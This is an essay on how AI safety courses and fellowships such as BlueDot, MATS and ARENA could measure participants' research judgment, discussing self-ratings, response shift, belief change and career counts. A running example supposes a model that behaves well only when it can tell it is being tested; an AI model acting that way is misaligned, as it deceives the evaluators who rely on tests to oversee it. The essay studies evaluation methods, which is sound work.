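# Measuring research judgment in AI safety course participants

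## What research judgment is and what a measure of it must show

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Over the past several years, a number of organisations have set up courses and fellowships to bring newcomers into the field. They usually report what participants believe, how much participants think they have learned and where they go to work afterwards. Research judgment, which researchers often call "research taste", is the ability to choose research directions, assess proposals and evidence, and decide when to continue a line of work and when to stop. A course might improve participants' research judgment a great deal, or not at all, and produce the same survey answers and job placements.

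### The programmes

The best-known introductory courses come from BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that has taught free online courses since 2022. Its 30-hour course *Technical AI Safety* has six units, which participants take over six days or six weeks. For each unit, they read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight peers on a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert. The units cover the main families of technique, including mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations go on inside a neural network), AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check). BlueDot says the course gives participants a map of the field, which they can use to work out which open problems suit them.

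An earlier course in the same line, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, also promised a conceptual map, a tour of many research agendas, and help in developing one's own views on each topic. An agenda is a long-running programme of research with its own account of the problem and how to solve it. Developing one's own views on rival agendas comes fairly close to research judgment. But BlueDot advertises career outcomes. It says that it has trained more than 10,000 people and that hundreds now work on making AI go well, and it lists employers from Anthropic to NATO.

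Much of the data on judgment comes from MATS, which is a full-time research fellowship rather than an introductory course. Its *Summer 2026* cohort planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors over 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow works on a research project with a mentor, traditionally submits a research plan midway, and presents the work at a closing symposium. Some stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants, and the strongest applicants have a record of research or relevant competence. BlueDot Impact is less selective. In April 2026, it wrote that it rejects more than half of the applicants to its AGI Strategy course and about three-quarters of those to its governance course.

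BlueDot names MATS among the fellowships its course prepares people for, and in 2023 MATS offered its own participants an AI Safety Fundamentals course, Alignment 201, before their research began. But a MATS fellow working 40 hours a week spends at least 400 hours under an experienced researcher, while a discussion course involves 30 hours of reading and discussion. Because of this difference, a gain among MATS fellows is poor evidence that a discussion course produces one, though an instrument MATS has developed may still be useful to such a course.

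### What researchers mean by taste

MATS has the most explicit scheme. In their report for the programme on the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues wrote that MATS selects and develops people along three dimensions. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new work in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organisations and agendas, knowledge of many useful theorems and facts, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is the ability to steer research well, which covers knowing where to begin, which assumptions deserve doubt, which fresh hypotheses are worth a look and when to give up a line of research.

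The form MATS gave mentors to rate their scholars describes taste in practical terms. A scholar rated 1 out of 10 needs significant guidance. At 5, the scholar can tell when a project is stuck but will not necessarily find a better direction. At 7, the scholar can typically find and pursue fruitful directions alone, and at 10 could lead a research team. The scale therefore runs from dependence to independence. It is sensible for a fellowship to care about independence, but a scholar can work independently and still have the poor judgment to choose a bad direction.

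Interpretability researcher Chris Olah defines taste more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a set of rough notes, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Some researchers use the word more widely, for every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to pursue, which of two experiments would settle a doubt, and which claim the finished paper can support. The wider definition is more practical for measurement because small decisions come up often and their results are known within hours or days. Researchers choose problems rarely, and as Olah points out, it often takes months to test whether an idea was good, so they get only a few pieces of real feedback on such choices in a year.

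Programmes differ in how much they let participants choose their own problems and experiments. About a quarter of the 2023 MATS scholars reported total creative control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one. One cybersecurity stream in summer 2026 assigns the direction and leaves fellows "significant tactical freedom", so they can show skill in choosing experiments but have almost no chance to show it in choosing problems.

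### What it is not

Knowledge is the quality most easily confused with research judgment. Olah calls theoretical knowledge "table stakes", meaning that taste requires it but also requires more. MATS's breadth scale gives its top score to someone who could talk to a researcher at any major alignment organisation and seem fluent in that organisation's agenda. A person could do this for ten organisations without having a defensible opinion about which of their agendas are worth pursuing.

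Technical skill is easier to distinguish from research judgment, at least in principle, and MATS now tries to test it separately. Applicants to its empirical track for winter 2027 take one or two standardised assessments, which cover research taste and technical implementation. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant to an earlier round describes a coding test and a taste test of about an hour and a half each. MATS's own analysis, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, found almost no correlation (0.03) in the summer 2026 round between scores on the taste test and a composite of applicants' research, technical and soft skills. This could be because taste is a separate ability, but a test that measured nothing would give the same result, so the figure means little without knowing what else the scores predict.

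Confidence and motivation are easier to mistake for research judgment, because they tend to rise during a good programme and the rise feels like progress. When MATS asked its 2023 scholars how far the programme had improved their ability to iterate on a research direction, one answered that they had mostly gained confidence in stating hypotheses. That confidence may well be worth having, since a timid researcher may not test their ideas, but it does not make the hypotheses better. Mentors rate motivation separately on their form, from 1 (the person works on alignment by coincidence) to 10 (improving AI-related outcomes is by far their main motive). Strong commitment can even get in the way of good judgment. The first failure of taste on Olah's list is staying attached to one research direction after the reasons for it have weakened.

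Participants' beliefs are the easiest thing to record in a course, but they can reveal little about research judgment. Suppose Ana and Ben each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before taking the same course and at 30% afterwards. A survey of belief change would show a 20-point increase for both. Both also give the same reason, which is that they now worry a model might behave well only when it can tell it is being tested.

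A facilitator describes two experiments to Ana and Ben, who are taking the course, and asks which they would run on a particular model. The first gives the model ten thousand more questions from a standard safety test. The second gives it pairs of requests that are identical except that one contains cues suggesting a test, and compares its behaviour. Ana chooses the first because it yields more data, while Ben chooses the second and can explain his choice.

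Some made-up numbers illustrate his reason. Suppose both start at even odds on whether the model behaves differently under test, and the model has, say, a 90% chance of passing the long safety test whether it does or not. A pass then leaves the odds unchanged, however many questions the test contains. Suppose also that the paired comparison has a 60% chance of showing a clear gap if the worry is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Finding a gap would then raise Ben's estimate from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%, and finding none would lower it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%.

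Ana may still be the better programmer and may have read more papers, and her 30% may be the right figure. But she lacks a sense of which evidence would bear on that figure, and neither the belief survey nor a question about how much she learned would show this. A third participant who finished the course still at 10% could choose the second experiment as readily as Ben.

### Reliability, validity and the criterion

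Research judgment cannot be observed directly, so any evaluation has to measure a proxy for it. The first requirement of a proxy is reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result when the test form, the rater or the day changes. Even plain factual questions can be unreliable. One scholar in the 2023 MATS programme was asked how many alignment professionals they would feel comfortable approaching for advice, and said 30 at the start and 20 at the end. Rocket and colleagues attribute the drop to how the scholar answered each time, since scholars could not see their earlier responses. They also warn that mentors' assessments of scholars are not consistent with one another, because each mentor has different standards and priorities.

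An unreliable test can hide a real effect. Suppose a course raises every participant's judgment by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and participants take a test before and after it. If a person's score on any given day differs from the true value by a typical 15 points (one standard deviation), the difference between the two scores will have a typical error of about 21 points, and roughly a third of the participants will appear to have got worse. In a discussion group of eight, the average change will usually fall between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 25, so the organisers could not tell the course from a useless one. If the daily error were 5 points, only about 8% of participants would appear to decline, and the group's average gain would usually fall between 5 and 15 points.

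A larger group also helps, because random errors average out, but it does not improve validity, which is how far the evidence supports the claim that a score measures what its makers say it does. The application to MATS includes a 20-minute test of numerical literacy, probabilistic reasoning and spatial reasoning. A person could get nearly the same score on such a test every week, and the score could still be a poor guide to when they would abandon a failing project. But a score that is mostly noise cannot be a valid measure of anything.

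Checking a measure's validity requires a criterion, an outside outcome to compare the scores with. A driving test can be checked against later accidents, and a measure of research judgment against outcomes such as a mentor's ranking or a later paper. A useful criterion has to be independent of the measure being checked. If a mentor rates a scholar's taste and then uses the same impression to decide whether to recommend an extension, agreement between the rating and the recommendation shows mainly that the mentor is consistent. The criterion must also depend more on judgment than on the scholar's other advantages, and a paper depends on coding skill, computing budget and the quality of the idea the mentor provided.

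### A field without an agreed outcome

Alignment research has more trouble with criteria than most professions, because the outcome that matters is whether future AI systems turn out safe and whether a given piece of work contributed to that. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes much of the work as "fuzzy", meaning that it consists of tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that do alignment research, but they expect systematic, undetected errors in the output whether people or machines produce it, and they note that human researchers share biases. If so, asking more experts will not fully fix the standard, because they can all make the same mistake.

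Opinion is still the easiest standard to use. Olah suggests having a respected mentor rate one's ideas, which takes less effort than carrying them out but gives noisier feedback. Some of the researchers whose replies he collected are more sceptical of mentors' opinions. Christian Szegedy recalled that most of his errors came from heeding criticism from mentors he respected, and that everybody had at first called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed do not get asked for advice. MATS's choice of mentors adds to the difficulty. In 2023 its 15 mentors represented a dozen agendas, and the programme had deliberately diversified because some of those agendas might prove unviable. A scholar whom one mentor finds promising may therefore be promising only on that mentor's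 view of the problem.

A narrow, measurable result can be judged without relying on opinion. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks complains that without objective measures of progress, a small group of thought leaders in effect steers the field. For one sub-field, alignment auditing, which means searching a model for hidden flaws, he proposes scoring AI auditing agents on a standard set of test cases, though he stresses that much of the groundwork is still missing. One commenter replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. Marks agreed but defended his own as a carefully chosen exception. Another commenter said that before celebrating a rising number, one has to know that it tracks the thing one cares about. Both objections also apply to courses. A participant's success on a well-defined task gives a clear score, but the more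 precisely the task is defined, the less it usually requires the participant to choose a research direction.

The remaining option is to wait and see which lines of work produce useful results. That takes years, and by then the participants will have had other mentors, jobs and collaborators.

The trouble is worse for some research judgments than for others. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a lot of alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about the conceptual parts, which rely on thinking an issue through, as in philosophy or futurism, and where agreement has been much weaker. Ben's choice between two experiments is an empirical matter, since someone could run both and look at the results. Whether interpretability deserves ten more years of effort is a conceptual question,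 and comparisons like this between whole approaches take up much of an introductory course.

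## Participants' ratings of their own skill

Most organisers assess what a course taught by asking participants. On the last day, participants fill in a survey about how much they enjoyed the course, whether they would recommend it and how much they improved, usually on a scale from 1 to 10. Some organisers also ask participants to rate their skills on the first day, and count the difference between the first and last ratings as the gain.

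### What MATS asked

In summer 2023, MATS scholars rated their own understanding of the major alignment organisations' agendas at the beginning and end of the research phase. The average rating rose by 1.75 points on a 10-point scale. No researcher from those organisations tested the scholars' understanding.

MATS asked scholars about their research taste only at the end. They rated how much they felt the programme had "improved your ability to independently iterate on research direction" from 1 (no change) to 10 (a significant increase), and the average was 6.9. The average was 5.9 for a similar question about their ability to develop a theory of change, an account of how a piece of research would make AI safer. For technical skills, the average was 7.2, on a scale whose lowest point was "no improvement compared to my counterfactual summer" (the summer they would have had without MATS).

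Some of the written answers describe research judgment quite precisely. One scholar reported being more sceptical of their own hypotheses and better at "finding the most efficient way to disprove them", which is close to what Ben did when he chose the paired comparison. Another thought that talking to other scholars all day had improved their research iteration "perhaps by a factor of 3". These claims are at least about the right ability, but nobody checked them.

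MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort about their research taste at the start and end of the programme. Scholars rated how well they could design and update research proposals, notice their own confusion and abandon unproductive directions. MATS reported average gains of 1.35 points in taste, 1.25 in theory of change, 1.53 in technical skills and 1.93 in knowledge of the field.

The 6.9 from summer and the 1.35 from winter come from different questions. The summer figure is a rating of improvement, and 6.9 is about two-thirds of the way from "no change" to "significant increase". The winter figure is a gain in rated skill, and 1.35 points is 15% of the distance from the bottom of the skill scale to the top. A scholar could move up by one point on the skill scale and sincerely call the improvement significant, so asking about improvement can produce a more impressive number than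 asking about skill.

Satisfaction scores are an even less direct measure of judgment than self-ratings, because people can be satisfied with a programme for reasons unrelated to their own judgment. Scholars in summer 2023 rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.9 on average, and the net promoter score (the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below) was 69. Alignment 201, which they took beforehand, averaged 6.8 and had a net promoter score of −18. One scholar wrote that they would have worked on "far less promising stuff" without their mentor's sense of taste. That scholar would have an excellent reason to recommend MATS even if their own taste had not changed at all.

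### Self-ratings in 2026

More recent figures come from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a five-week programme in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety work. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025), MATS's post on its summer 2025 cohort, introduces the scholars' projects instead of giving such figures.

ARENA surveyed all 26 people who completed its May–June 2026 programme, once before it began and once on the last day. Participants rated their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations of language models. Gains were larger on questions about particular tasks. For example, confidence in building one standard type of reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. The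 29 participants in the January–February 2026 programme reported similar gains, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations.

None of these questions is about choosing a research direction. One of the three goals of ARENA's second run was to help participants inform their own views about different alignment agendas. ARENA's four success criteria in 2026 are finding good participants, teaching them machine learning, connecting them to the AI safety community and speeding up their careers.

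The skill in the 2026 survey closest to research judgment is designing an evaluation, which means deciding what to test a model on and what the result would show. Average confidence in this rose from 5.0 to 8.1, and general confidence was higher at the end of the evaluations week than at the end of the other two main technical weeks. But some participants still wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Participants also often felt that the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track.

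ARENA is also inconsistent in how it interprets the ratings. The January cohort rated itself higher than earlier cohorts in reinforcement learning and evaluations, both before and after the programme. ARENA called self-assessment an imperfect measure but thought the scores fitted its impression of a "particularly high-powered" group. The next cohort rated itself lower at the start. ARENA said this did not indicate a weaker group, since admission had been more competitive than ever, and suggested that the many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of how much they had yet to learn. Both readings may be right, but if ARENA treats high ratings as evidence of ability and attributes low ones to modesty, the ratings add little to what it already believed from its admissions process.

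### A programme for independent thinkers

The Alignment Mapping Program came much closer to teaching research judgment. In *The Alignment Mapping Program*, Ånestrand, Hallgren and Utilop (2025) argue that standard AI safety education relies on existing frameworks and can stifle independent thought. They intended their eight-week programme as a step between an introductory course and a fellowship like MATS.

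In the first week, participants listed the ways misaligned AI could cause harm and arranged them in a map of problems and subproblems. In the second, they picked the most critical subproblems, sketched solutions and looked for ways those solutions might fail. In the third, they worked out where they could best contribute. For the next four weeks, they compared their maps with the work of established researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, building a simplified model of how each researcher approaches the problem. The last week was for planning projects.

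About 25 people took part in the 2024 pilot, in five cohorts. The published evidence consists of a handful of comments and a survey with five respondents, three of whom believed the programme should be a core recommended part of every AI safety researcher's path. One participant said the mapping exercises had given them a clearer picture of the field, though that picture may be wrong.

The first three weeks got the most positive feedback, and about 30% of participants dropped out after them. Participants built a view in the early weeks and tested it against other people's research in the later ones, so the praise mostly concerns the part of the programme in which they had the least chance of discovering that they were mistaken. One participant objected to newcomers continuing to work from their first plan, because their beliefs are raw and likely to change. Another was unsure whether their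 homework was good enough.

The pilot could have produced better evidence with little extra work, because its participants were already writing down their reasoning. The organisers could have asked them to redraw their maps in the final week, then given both versions to an experienced researcher without saying which came first. The pilot shows that some people liked the exercises, but it gives no evidence about whether they became better independent thinkers.

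### The standard moves

Subtracting a participant's first rating from their second makes sense only if they used the same scale both times. A good course can change that scale, because it also teaches participants what good work looks like. Psychologists call this change response shift.

Suppose Ana rates her ability to assess evidence at 6 before her course, because she can read a paper and follow its statistics. By the end, she can spot some papers in which the model may have known it was being tested, but she knows she misses others, so she rates herself at 5. Looking back, she would now rate her earlier ability at 2. The standard survey, which compares her ratings from before and after the course, shows a one-point drop, even though she
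improved by three points when both ratings use her current standard.

Something like this may have happened at MATS in summer 2023, when more scholars named software engineering experience as a career obstacle at the end of the programme than at the beginning. Two months of research is unlikely to have made them worse engineers. MATS suggests that they may have discovered obstacles they had underestimated, and that some may have switched to career paths with different requirements.

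Two scholars in the same cohort had their ratings of their understanding of alignment agendas fall by one point. MATS suggested that they may have answered inconsistently, or realised that their earlier understanding was less complete than they had thought. A past participant suggested instead that the two scholars really did understand less. This person had concentrated on a few areas during MATS and spent less time reading across the field. Someone replying agreed that forgetting was plausible, because scholars had given their first rating just after finishing Alignment 201, a course designed for breadth.

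The one-point fall in the scholars' ratings could mean that they forgot some of what they knew or that they came to see the gaps in their knowledge. Forgetting would count against the course, whereas seeing those gaps would count in its favor, because it is something close to judgment. A short factual test on the agendas, taken at both dates, would help to tell which happened, since scholars who had forgotten the material would probably score lower the second time and those who had only become more self-critical would not.

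The meaning of the average gain of 1.75 points also depends on when scholars first rated themselves. If they had just finished Alignment 201, their starting score already included whatever that course taught them. The gain would then have come during the research phase and would not be evidence that the introductory course worked.

One way to deal with response shift is to ask people at the end to rate both their current skill and their skill at the start, judging both by their current standards. George Howard and colleagues tested this in five studies, published in 1979 as *Internal Invalidity in Pretest-Posttest Self-Report Evaluations*. In one study, a workshop was meant to make US Air Force personnel less dogmatic, but before-and-after ratings did not show the expected improvement. In interviews, participants said they had not realised at the start how dogmatic they were. Howard and colleagues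 concluded that rating the starting point afterwards measured change more accurately than rating it beforehand.

At the end of its programme, ARENA now asks participants how accurately they think they judged their knowledge five weeks earlier. In the January 2026 cohort, roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it and got it right. In the summer cohort, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two said they had overestimated. If ARENA had sharply raised most participants' standards, many more of them should have said they had overestimated their knowledge. So response shift does not seem to hide a large gain in technical skills, and participants who underestimated themselves at the start will have reported gains that are too big.

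Ratings made in hindsight have their own bias, however, because people who have put effort into a course expect to have improved. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study skills programme or a waiting list. Students who took the programme later remembered their initial skills as worse than they had said at the time, while those on the waiting list did not. The programme did not improve grades. Asking participants to look back can therefore reveal a gain that response shift has hidden, but it can also lead them to report improvement that did not happen.

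### Who answers, and compared with what

End-of-course surveys miss people who dropped out, so they can overstate the average gain. Suppose 25 people start a course, eight leave having learned nothing, and the other 17 each improve by 2 points. An accurate survey of those who finished would show an average gain of 2, but the average for everyone who started is about 1.4. The survey average could be even higher if only a few enthusiasts reply. The Alignment Mapping Program had both problems, since many participants left and only five people answered the survey.

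ARENA's 2026 surveys are much more complete. Of the 27 people who started the summer programme, one left and everybody else answered. Surveys sent out longer after a programme usually get lower response rates. In 2024, MATS got replies from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of them. MATS warns that the 123 respondents to its late 2025 alumni survey are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and that their views on what MATS did for them are subjective and not a controlled estimate.

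Even with full replies, answers to a question about the "counterfactual summer" depend on scholars imagining what they would have learned in another job or on their own, then comparing it with what they learned at MATS. Seventeen of the 2023 scholars answered an optional question of this kind. Nine said they would have spent the summer somewhat less usefully without MATS, and eight said much less usefully. People who had chosen MATS over the alternatives would probably give these answers whether or not they had chosen well.

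Guesses like these also vary widely. MATS asked scholars what size of grant they would have valued as much as their coaching sessions. The median answer was $750 and the average was $3,705. One scholar said $40,000 and confirmed that it was not a typo.

ARENA asks participants how long it would have taken them to learn the same material unsupervised. The average estimate for the whole summer 2026 curriculum was about 9.6 weeks, including 3.3 weeks for the reinforcement learning material and 1.3 for evaluations. But one participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than learning it faster. Without ARENA, that person may not have studied it, and an estimate in weeks does not capture this.

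### How well people know their own ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of themselves with their measured performance in academic ability, language, medical skills, sport and work. The average correlation was 0.29, and the results of individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

A correlation of 0.29 means that self-ratings predict performance only slightly better than chance. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people who rate themselves in the top half will perform in the top half, compared with 50% if self-ratings were unrelated to performance. Zell and Krizan also found closer agreement when people rated a specific skill rather than a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. Research judgment is broad and complex, and newcomers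 to AI safety have hardly practised it, so their ratings of it are probably less accurate than average. Their ratings of a more specific skill, such as building a particular kind of agent, should be more reliable.

These correlations compare people with one another at a single time, but a course organiser wants to know whether people can tell how much they have just learned. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), a randomised experiment with about 150 students on an introductory physics course at Harvard. For one class, half the students listened to a polished lecture while the other half worked through the same material in small groups, trying problems before the instructor explained them. The halves swapped methods for the next class, on a different topic. After each class, the students said how much they felt they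 had learned and took a multiple-choice test.

Students who had worked through the problems scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test than those who had heard the lecture, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the lower ratings partly to the greater mental effort of active learning, which students took as a sign of poor learning.

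The experiment covered single physics classes, where the answers are known, and its result may not carry over to a course on open research questions. If it does, an AI safety course that made participants choose between experiments, commit to an answer and find out they were wrong might teach more judgment than a series of clear talks but get worse ratings. An organiser who chose between two course formats by asking participants how much they had learned could then easily pick the worse one. Lowering all self-ratings by a fixed amount would not correct this, because the error depends on how the course is taught.

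In winter 2023–24, MATS compared mentors' ratings of its scholars, made halfway through the programme, with the average of each scholar's self-ratings at the start and end. The ratings diverged on technical skills and on knowledge of the field, and mentors tended to rate scholars higher than the scholars rated themselves. This is evidence against assuming that participants always overrate themselves, although mentors have biases too, so the scholars' ratings weren't necessarily wrong.

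### What self-ratings are good for

Self-ratings are quick to collect, and participants are the best source on some questions that a test of research judgment would not answer. ARENA's daily feedback form takes about two minutes. Participants say, among other things, how well they worked with that day's programming partner, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose future pairs. In the summer 2026 survey, around ten of the 26 participants raised problems with the morning lectures, most often that they were rushed. Participants also complained about the 40-minute journey to the office and about having to sleep without air conditioning during a London heatwave. ARENA now plans to require air conditioning for summer programmes.

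Overall enjoyment fell from 9.7 in ARENA's winter cohort to 8.8 in its summer cohort, but the self-rated gain in reinforcement learning was 3 points in both. Participants seem able to separate how much they liked a programme from how much they think they learned, which makes their complaints more useful.

Feedback can mislead organisers even about logistics, though those mistakes are usually easier to spot. In 2023, MATS scholars rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones. MATS prefers in-person seminars, other things being equal, but notes that the comparison depends on which researchers live near San Francisco and which talks scholars chose to attend. A few comments from participants were enough for Ånestrand and colleagues to cut the reading to two or three hours a week and rethink the four weeks in which people had dropped out.

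Self-ratings of skill are more useful when the question names a task that an instructor could set. If a participant rates herself 8 out of 10 at building a reinforcement learning agent, an instructor can check by asking her to build one that afternoon. Her rating for turning back from unproductive research directions is harder to check, because she may not face a real case for months, and even then she may not know which direction was unproductive.

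## Changes in risk estimates and career plans

Organisers who do not want to rely on participants' self-rated skill can measure changes in their views on AI or track the jobs they later take. To measure a change in views, organisers only need to ask the same question before and after the course, and they can often find career moves on LinkedIn.

### A survey at a Harvard talk

A good recent example of belief change comes from a public talk rather than a course. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, from Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. The audience asked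 questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' answers to the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

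About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their mean confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. More than half (54) chose the same range both times. The rest moved mostly upwards, and those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
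|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The rise is good evidence that the event changed what people said. Kestin and Soares compared each person with themselves, so the rise cannot come from sceptics leaving before the second survey. Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so news and other reading are unlikely explanations. But the survey cannot show whether the change lasted a week. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about the danger of AI may feel some pressure to report a higher estimate, even anonymously.

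The survey also can't show whether anyone reasoned better. To tell, Kestin and Soares would have needed either the right answer, which nobody has, or a record of people's reasoning. When Grace and colleagues put a similar question to AI researchers in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If those answers are the standard, the Harvard audience's estimates started far too high and became less accurate as they rose, but if Soares's book is the standard, they became more accurate.

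The rise in confidence is also inconclusive. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that participants were updating their beliefs. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on average. Some extra confidence is reasonable for someone who was guessing and has now heard the main arguments and a few replies. But a fluent speaker can make listeners overestimate how much they understand, as happened to the Harvard physics students after a polished lecture.

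Even the pattern in the table is less certain than it looks, because the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind may have concluded that they couldn't have known much before. That would put people who changed their views a lot into the "a little" group and exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

### Changes of mind that people can foresee

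A rule of probability seems to offer a way to judge belief change without knowing the right answer. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning something new, weighted by how likely they think each one is. For a claim H and a possible finding E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

Ben's paired comparison had an overall 35% chance of finding a gap, which would raise his estimate from 50% to about 86%, and a 65% chance of finding none, which would lower it to about 31%. The weighted average of these two estimates is 0.35 × 86% + 0.65 × 31%, or about 50%, the same as his starting estimate. Ben can therefore expect to change his mind, but not in a particular direction on average.

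Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, signs up for a course, and confidently expects to leave it with an estimate of 30%. If she thinks the course will give her good reasons for 30%, she already has grounds to raise her estimate. Otherwise, she must expect something other than evidence to change her mind, such as an eloquent facilitator or the wish to agree with her group.

The rule applies to the average change, not to the number of people who move each way. Someone at 20% might have an 80% chance of falling to 10% and a 20% chance of rising to 60%, which averages 20%. In a large group of such people facing separate questions, about four out of five would move down even if they all reasoned correctly. But among the 15 Harvard attendees who knew a little about the subject, nine moved up and nobody moved down to offset them.

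Soares need not have won the newcomers over with rhetoric, because the rule only covers changes that people could foresee themselves, and an observer may know something they don't. Suppose a newcomer whose estimate is 20% thinks there is a 25% chance that the case for AI risk is strong enough to raise it to 50%, and a 75% chance that the case is weak enough to lower it to 10%. Her expected estimate after the talk is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, which is still 20%. A friend who has read the book and knows that she will find the case strong can predict that her estimate will rise to 50%. The newcomer has made no mistake, just as pupils make no mistake when their maths teacher can predict that they will come to believe there is no largest prime number.

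A larger audience would not help much, because everyone heard the same talk. If its argument was stronger than newcomers expected, all of them should have raised their risk estimates. Following the same people through talks on many different risks would reveal more. If they left more worried every time, then after the first few talks they should have begun to expect this and allow for it.

Everyone in the room could tell from the title of Soares's book which side he would take, which gives some reason for suspicion. A careful listener expects an advocate to sound convincing, and should become less worried if the case is weaker than she expected. Perhaps the talk exceeded the expectations of every newcomer whose estimate changed, or perhaps some of them forgot to allow for his being an advocate. Small falls may also have gone unrecorded, because someone who dropped from 58% to 42% would have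 chosen the same range both times.

The experts' behaviour fits the rule, since people who already know the arguments have little reason to change their views when they hear them again. But it would also fit if people with settled opinions are hard to persuade with any argument, good or bad. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments, such as the argument that language models may interpret human values better because they learn from human data. Only two experts changed their views, which is too few to say why.

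A course organiser could partly test for foreseeable change by asking participants on the first day what risk estimate they expect to give on the last. If a group's average estimate is 10% but it expects to finish at 25%, its beliefs are already inconsistent. If the group expects to stay at 10% but finishes at 30%, the participants did not foresee the change, though the arguments that persuaded them may still be bad.

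### Counting careers

Career outcomes are easier to verify than beliefs. BlueDot Impact's most detailed count, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, covers the 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, which members of its founding team ran before they set up BlueDot. Staff estimated from the CVs, LinkedIn profiles and career plans in applications that 18 of the 342 people they accepted already worked on AI safety. To track later careers, they searched for each person online and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They counted 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

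BlueDot Impact claimed that the course caused only some of the 105 moves. In their applications, 85 of these people had said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claimed only to have helped them find roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career and either planned a different one or had no plan. BlueDot compared their plans with what they later did, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not have been in the field without the course. But the post's conclusion credits the course with all 20.

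The estimate treats an applicant's stated plan as a forecast of what they would have done without the course, so it could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway, since even applicants with no plan to work in AI safety were interested enough to apply, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave people another reason to think about the subject. Many people who hope to change career never do, so the course may have been decisive for some of the 85.

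At BlueDot's figure of £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000. That is around £1,400 each if the right count is the 105 people, or £7,500 each if it is the 20.

Neither number is strong evidence of what people learned. BlueDot admits that in 2022 the organisers did not know whether participants did the readings or who attended each session, apart from what some facilitators reported. A person who accepted a place, skipped every discussion and later joined an AI safety team would still count towards the 123.

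Even for people who attended everything, getting a job depends on much more than judgment. Suppose Ana has savings, meets a researcher through her discussion group and programs well enough to pass a coding test, while Ben can't afford to leave his current job. Ben is better at telling which experiment would settle a question, but two years later Ana works in AI safety and he doesn't, so a count of participants working in the field includes only her.

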